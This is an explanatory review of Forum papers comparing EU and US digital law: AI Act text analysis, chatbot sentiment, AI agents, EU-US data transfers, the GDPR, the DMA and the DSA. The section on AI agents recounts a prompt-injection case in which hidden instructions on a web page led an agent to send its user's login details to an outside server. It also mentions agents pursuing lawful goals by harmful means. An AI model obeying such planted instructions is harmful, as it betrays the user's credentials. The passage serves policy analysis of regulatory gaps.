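| "system" | once | 120 times |
| Fifty other words, also in both texts | 7 times each | 7 times each |
| Share of "shall" among all these words | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| Score of "shall" | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Both texts contain "shall" the same number of times, and its share of the words is less than a quarter lower in Text B, but Text B's score is half as high because it repeats "system". The real Act also repeats "system" constantly, so Nizza's numbers could reflect that repetition as much as any difference in how the two sides express commands. The Act also uses "shall" in its main lists of duties for both providers and deployers. Some of the uses in the orders come from standard closing clauses, such as the one on how agencies "shall" implement the order.

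The text cleaning also raises doubts. The plural "requirements" appears among the scored terms, although reducing words to their dictionary forms should have made it singular. "Presidential" is prominent in the American word cloud, perhaps because the official journal prints "Presidential Documents" at the top of its pages. These problems make the exact scores less reliable but don't overturn the broad findings.

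Nizza then used Word2Vec, which gives each word a list of numbers, here 100, based on the words around it. Words used in similar contexts end up close together. Nizza trained one model on all the texts, then reduced the result to three dimensions to map it. Words found only in the Act form a dense cluster, while those found only in the orders are more scattered. Nizza connects the scatter with the fragmentation of American regulation.

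That reading is doubtful. The model included every word that occurred even once, and one occurrence is far too little to learn how a word is used. The texts also cover different subjects. "Construction" is an American term on the map, but one of the four orders is about building data centers, so the word probably reflects that order's topic.

### Are the two sets of texts comparable?

The choice of texts is a bigger problem than the mathematics, because the AI Act is a statute that binds companies, while an executive order is mainly an instruction from the president to the government. *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the January order as applying primarily to government. Nizza observes that the orders lack terms for binding duties on private companies and takes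 this as evidence of an American style of governance, but it can be explained at least as well by the fact that executive orders are mainly directed at the government.

A fairer comparison would set the Act against New York's and California's laws on AI developers, or the orders against the Commission's plans for AI investment and computing infrastructure. Nizza's own footnotes suggest that the result would change. In one, Nizza writes that Biden's order resembled the Act in its commitments on accountability, bias and testing before release. Both orders came from the same legal culture within 15 months, so Nizza at least partly measured the policy of one administration.

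Word counts also can't show what a legal term does in practice. Nizza treats the Act's vocabulary as a sign of a system built on rights. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) disputes that reading of EU law and argues that the rights in it serve mainly to manage risks and balance interests. Frequent use of the word "fundamental" is consistent with both views.

### What the chatbots thought

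In the last part of the study, Nizza gave the legal texts to four chatbots (ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat), asked each for the texts' strengths, weaknesses and gaps, and then asked for a comparison. A program called VADER scored the positive and negative words in the answers. All four chatbots' answers were more positive than negative about both sides' laws. Le Chat's were more positive about the Act, and the three American chatbots' were more positive about the orders.

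Mistral is a French company, and Nizza raises the possibility that chatbots favor their home country's law, but warns that the sample is too small and the models too complex for a causal conclusion. Chance alone could produce the pattern, because four models choosing between the two sides at random would all favor their home side one time in sixteen. The four also aren't fully independent, since Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, which also run ChatGPT.

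The scores measure the sentiment of the chatbots' comments, not of the laws, but Nizza's introduction presents them as evidence that the European texts are cautious and the American ones optimistic. VADER also relies largely on a list of words with fixed scores, so an answer that praises the Act for preventing "harm" can score lower because of that word.

Some of the comments are also wrong. ChatGPT criticized the Act for lacking technical thresholds, though the Act has a well-known one for computing power. Gemini attributed definitions to the Act's preamble that are mostly in Article 3. Nizza reports both errors without correcting them. The paper does link to the full conversations, so readers can check them.

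Nizza concludes that the findings confirm the need for a hybrid of European safeguards and American flexibility. Herbosch (2026), in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, likewise rejects a forced choice between safety and innovation. A hybrid may be a good idea, but counting words can't show which law prevents more harm or costs less, so the case for it has to rest on other evidence.

### AI agents and the gaps in both systems

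The newest comparison, Margaret Warthon's No. 153 from June 2026, is about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as browsers and email along the way. In the abstract, Warthon identifies three risks that cross borders:

- An agent may pursue a lawful goal by unlawful or harmful means.
- Each outside tool an agent calls on gives attackers another way in and makes the agent's actions harder to trace.
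- Agents often depend on models, cloud services and data centers that a foreign company controls, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

Warthon argues that neither EU nor US law has a complete framework for these risks. The abstract doesn't say which provisions are missing, so the claim has to be checked against the Act.

The Act never uses the word "agent", as the podcast The Digital Transformation Playbook notes, but its definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy". Several articles address Warthon's first two concerns if an agent is high-risk. Article 9 requires risk management, Article 12 requires automatic logging, and Article 14 requires human oversight, including a way to stop the system. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to manipulate it.

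However, most of this depends on how the agent is used. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that books hotels and reads its owner's email generally isn't, even though it can do real damage. ThreatCluster's *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* recounts a case in which an attacker hid instructions in a web page, and an agent that visited the page followed them and sent its user's login details to an outside server. If that agent was an ordinary personal assistant, the articles on logs, oversight and security wouldn't apply to it. The developer of the underlying model might have duties on systemic risk, but those concern large-scale dangers more than the theft of one user's login details.

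Article 25 is one provision that fits badly even for high-risk agents. It requires the provider to make written agreements with suppliers of tools and components, so that it gets the information it needs to comply. This works when an engineer chooses the tools in advance, but it works poorly when the agent picks an unfamiliar online service in the middle of a task, so the gap Warthon describes does exist here.

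The Act does more to hold foreign AI providers accountable than to reduce Europe's dependence on them. It covers providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, and it requires many foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. But it doesn't give Europe its own models or data centers. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, want the EU to reduce its dependence on American frontier models and to monitor autonomous cyber operations in real time. Those are tasks for industrial and security policy, so it would be odd to fault the Act, a product safety law, for leaving them out.

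The gap is wider in American law. New York's safety law covers large developers and California's chatbot law covers companion chatbots, so a small company's business agent can fall outside both. Tort law applies to any agent in principle, but a victim must identify which of several companies caused the harm, and one of them may be abroad.

Warthon examines three complements to legislation. The first is legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow the law. The main difficulty in applying it across the Atlantic is choosing whose law to follow. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment* (2026) reports the legal scholar Boeglin's case for using legal norms to guide AI, and raises the question of whether developers will adapt their systems to each country's rules or stay out of some countries. An agent that works for an American client on a European website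 may have to comply with both American and European law in a single task.

The second complement is Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. It can shape an agent's behavior wherever the agent operates, but the developer usually writes the principles, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them.

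The third complement, technical standards, could specify how agents should identify themselves, record their actions and limit their access to tools. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic could adopt the same standards without waiting for legislators to agree. However, the EU's standards for the AI Act are already late. None of the three complements would compensate the user whose login details the agent gave away. That user would still need a claim under product liability, contract or negligence law.

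## What has the Forum published on data protection and platforms?

Forum authors have written at least five papers on when companies may send Europeans' personal data to the United States. Other papers examine how the GDPR and the AI Act overlap, or compare the EU's rules for large platforms with American antitrust and free-speech law.

### Why two data agreements failed

The GDPR restricts exports of personal data because, according to the blog EU Law Analysis (2025), it no longer covers the data once it is in another country. One lawful way to export data is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that the other country's law protects personal data well enough. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, sets a strict test for this. Lee (2026) explains in *Schrems III* that the protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, especially in its limits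 on surveillance and access to judicial redress.

The Court has struck down two adequacy decisions on the United States, both after complaints by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems. The first, struck down in *Schrems I* (2015), supported Safe Harbor, which according to Lawfare offered little more than companies' own promises to protect data and left American surveillance powers unchanged. The second, struck down in *Schrems II* (2020), supported Safe Harbor's successor, Privacy Shield. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American service providers, and Europeans had no independent tribunal to complain to. In *Key Legal Issues of the EU's New U.S. Data Protection Adequacy Decision* (No. 99), Barczentewicz (2023) identifies effective redress as the key issue in *Schrems II*.

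Theodorakis and Tzeferakou (2023), in *The EU-US Data Privacy Framework* (No. 109), describe the third attempt at a framework for EU-US data transfers. In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limits intelligence agencies' access to data to what is necessary and proportionate. The order also created the Data Protection Review Court to decide complaints. The Commission adopted a new adequacy decision on 10 July 2023. American companies can join the framework by certifying that they follow its principles.

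Locatelli (2024), in *Bridging Privacy Rights and National Security* (No. 116), sets out the early criticisms of the framework: companies still certify themselves, American oversight is weak, and Section 702 remains unreformed. Locatelli adds that EU member states disagree among themselves about legitimate surveillance, which makes it harder for the EU to criticize others. The charge of double standards is fair, but it doesn't help the framework much in court, because the legal test compares American law with EU law, not with the practices of European intelligence services.

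### Latombe's case and the doubts about the framework

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the review court wasn't independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected the whole case on 3 September 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, the General Court answered the independence argument by pointing out that the review court's judges serve fixed terms and that the government can dismiss them only for cause.

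In No. 151, Lee accepts that the ruling confirms the framework was legal at the time of review, but still calls the framework "structurally weak", mainly because its safeguards depend on institutions inside the executive branch.

Suppose someone in Vienna files a complaint because they suspect that an American agency has read their emails. An intelligence official in charge of civil liberties reviews the complaint first, and the review court can then examine the result. Both steps depend on Biden's executive order. Mak (2026) points out in *Transatlantic Perspectives on Digital Platform Governance and Competition Policy* that a later president could revoke that order without asking Congress. The complainant would then have nobody in Washington to complain to, even though American protection would still count as adequate under the Commission's decision.

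Later events have strengthened Lee's argument. The General Court considered only the facts as of July 2023, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026). In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog over American surveillance, and left the board unable to function. Schrems's organisation, noyb, says the review court has even weaker legal protection than the board had.

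On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that the president may now remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the promises companies make under the framework. SCL's *Schrems III and the UK-US Data Bridge* reports noyb's point that the adequacy decision cites the agency's independence 259 times. In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, asked the Commission to review the framework.

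The officials who run the framework reject these doubts, as Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce says the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments and has a duty to do so. Most complaints should never reach the FTC, because a person can first go to the company, an independent complaints body and binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission adds that the ruling mainly concerns commercial oversight, not government access to data, and doesn't affect the GDPR's other tools for exporting data.

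Klingvall's distinction matters because both *Schrems* rulings were based on surveillance, which *Slaughter* doesn't change. But EU law also requires independent oversight of companies, so the FTC's position could be a separate problem. The other tools for transferring data are also a limited fallback. The best known are standard contractual clauses, contract terms approved by the Commission. Meta relied on them after *Schrems II* and received a record fine of 1.2 billion euros for it in May 2023. The clauses might still work if the Court struck down the framework only because of the FTC, but they would have the same defect if it did so because of surveillance.

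Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Thought for the Week*, Schrems expects the Court to dismiss the case for lack of standing, an issue the General Court avoided. That would leave the framework in place without the Court deciding whether it is valid. Schrems was drafting a separate challenge in August but had not filed it by mid-November. According to CEPA's *US Supreme Court Jeopardizes Transatlantic Data Deal*, the framework remains in force until the Court annuls the decision or the Commission withdraws or amends it. More than 3,700 organisations take part in the framework.

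### One refused loan under two laws

Two papers in the EU law series connect the GDPR with the AI Act. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (No. 118), uses experience with the GDPR to predict how enforcement of the AI Act will go. Buchheister (2025), in *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* (No. 115), asks whether the two laws protect people from biased decisions.

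Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, and the software refuses an application without any employee looking at it. The GDPR allows a fully automated decision of this importance only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant has explicitly consented. The two laws then impose these duties:

| | GDPR | AI Act (from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|
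| Before use | The bank needs a legal basis for using the data and must assess the risks to applicants | The vendor must meet the high-risk requirements; the bank must assess the effects on fundamental rights |
| Notice | The bank must tell applicants that it decides automatically and explain the logic | The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system |
| Human involvement | The applicant can demand that a person review the refusal | The bank must have a competent person oversee the system |
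| Sensitive data, such as ethnicity | The bank can use it only under narrow exceptions | The vendor can use it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions |
| After the refusal | The applicant can see their own data and contest the decision | The applicant can ask what role the system played and what the main reasons were |

The GDPR mostly gives rights to the individual applicant. Those rights don't help much against bias, because an applicant can't tell from their own file whether the software refuses women more often than men with the same income. The vendor can find out by testing the software on many applicants, and the AI Act requires the vendor to look for such bias in its data. Testing for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity, so the Act permits its use. The European Parliament's *Algorithmic discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR* (2025) describes the relationship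 between the two laws as an open question.

Buchheister objects that the AI Act's helpful provisions cover only high-risk systems and that companies assess the risk category themselves. The second objection is weak for loans, because the Act lists credit scoring by name and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever the vendor's own assessment. The first objection is stronger, because the Act's list covers software that prices life and health insurance but not car insurance. A driver who pays more because of a biased model would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and general discrimination law.

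Zhou thinks the Act's risk-based framework may help authorities focus their resources where they matter most, but warns that its categories could be ambiguous. A separate difficulty in the loan example is that two authorities could examine the same refusal. The data protection authority would enforce the GDPR, while the financial supervisor would normally enforce the AI Act against the bank.

*The GDPR and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act* (Yazgan 2026, No. 150), a student paper, compares the EU regulation with an American bill that Congress hasn't passed. American credit applicants already have some protection, since a 1974 law on credit discrimination entitles them to the reasons for a refusal.

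### Duties in advance or lawsuits afterwards

In No. 148, Mak, a lecturer at the University of Bristol, compares how the EU and the United States control the largest platforms. The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", which are companies that connect businesses with consumers on a very large scale. The Commission presumes that a company is one if it has:

- annual EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros or a market value of at least 75 billion; and
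- a core service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

By May 2024 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft's grant funds the Forum. Gatekeepers have to follow a fixed list of rules even if no one has brought a case against them. The US Congress hasn't passed a comparable law, so the government has to sue under antitrust statutes from 1890 and 1914, define the market, and prove that the company has monopoly power and has harmed competition.

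App stores show the difference. Suppose a music app wants to tell its iPhone users that a subscription costs less on its website. In the EU, the DMA bars Apple from preventing this, and in April 2025 the Commission fined Apple 500 million euros for breaking the rule. In the United States, the game developer Epic had to sue Apple to get a court order against similar restrictions. The court later found Apple in wilful contempt for trying to get around the order.

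Giuseppe Colangelo, who has co-written at least nine papers in the Forum's two series, worked on these questions before the DMA's duties applied. The University of Vienna lists his paper with Oscar Borgogno, No. 83, under a title that raises "platform and device neutrality" as a possible new transatlantic rulebook for app stores. For now, such rules are mainly European. The DMA requires gatekeepers to let users delete pre-installed apps and install apps from outside the gatekeeper's own store. An American bill with similar aims, the Open App Markets Act, has been reintroduced in Congress, but it is uncertain whether it will pass.

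No. 55, by Marco Cappai and Colangelo, has a subtitle about a "more regulatory approach" to antitrust law in both systems. A September 2025 ruling on Google fits that description. An American judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered the company to share some search data with qualified competitors, under rules that last six years. These rules resemble regulation, although they bind only one company and came only after a trial.

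Mak argues that duties set in advance work faster. The Commission issued its first DMA fines about a year after the duties took effect, whereas the FTC spent five years on a case against Meta and lost it in November 2025. The court held that Meta's market included TikTok and YouTube, and that the FTC had to prove current monopoly power, not monopoly power at the time Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp.

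The comparison favors the DMA too much. Mak measures the EU's time from when the duties began, but the Commission had proposed the law in December 2020, more than four years before the first fines. Mak also says the American search case against Google took over four years to reach a finding of liability, but it ran from October 2020 to August 2024, a little under four years. Later DMA cases could still be much quicker because the law only had to be passed once, though this isn't guaranteed. The Centre for Future Generations reports a complaint from companies in aviation, hospitality and rail that Google still wasn't meaningfully complying two years after the Commission opened a case on how it favors its own services in search.

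Meta has faced action under the DMA, the GDPR, EU competition law and national competition law. Mak sees having several laws as a strength, because the EU can lose one case and continue with the others. But Mak also cites Colangelo's warning that authorities may overreach by using one law to act against conduct that another law permits.

### Speech on social media

In No. 73, Marie-Andrée Weiss compared EU and American approaches to free speech on social media. The paper predates the DSA, so it can't serve as a guide to current EU law.

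The DSA requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions but doesn't specify which lawful posts to remove. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must cover elections, children and fundamental rights in their risk assessments and pay for independent audits. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

American law leaves most of these choices to the platform. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post. The First Amendment protects their own decisions about what to show, as the Supreme Court explained in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). If false rumours about polling stations spread on a large platform before an election, the European Commission can ask what the company did to prepare, but an American regulator generally can't.

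Mak concludes that no agreement between the two governments could remove this difference. That is right for rules on which lawful posts platforms show, but *Moody* was mainly about state laws that stopped platforms from removing posts. It didn't settle whether Congress could require audits or risk reports.

### Could the two sides share enforcement?

Mak proposes collaborative rulemaking and shared enforcement tools. The EU and US could recognise each other's compliance systems and coordinate remedies when they pursue the same company. Mak would also revive the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, or create a similar forum, and develop common standards through the OECD and the G7. Mak argues that both sides already object to the same conduct, such as Apple's restrictions on app developers.

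Current politics make most of this unlikely. The Council held six ministerial meetings between 2021 and April 2024 but has been dormant since January 2025. The Trump administration calls the DMA and DSA unfair trade barriers and has imposed sanctions on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. The House Judiciary Committee has demanded technology companies' communications with EU officials who enforce the DSA, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Officials will hesitate to share confidential evidence if it could end up in such an inquiry.

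A more basic problem with mutual recognition is that the United States has no general compliance system for platforms that the EU could recognise. A court order against Google doesn't determine what Amazon must do. American recognition of DMA compliance would also be of little use to a company, because following the DMA isn't a defence to an American antitrust claim.

Coordinated remedies are more realistic because they don't need new laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings on how Google should share search data with competitors, including AI chatbot providers, and the American judgment also requires data sharing. European and American authorities could agree on technical formats and security checks, so that Google and its competitors need only one system. Seven (2026) argues in *Market Power in Digital Platforms and the Limits of Antitrust Law* (No. 146) that when authorities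 order data sharing, they should require real-time access that they can verify. A common design could include this requirement. However, both parties have appealed the American judgment, so a higher court might change the order after the system has been designed around it.

On content, the best prospect for agreement is sexual images shared or created without the subject's consent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law of May 2025, requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X over sexualised deepfakes from its chatbot, Grok. The US and the EU want much the same result, but the Commission is using the DSA, which the House committee has called a "foreign censorship threat".
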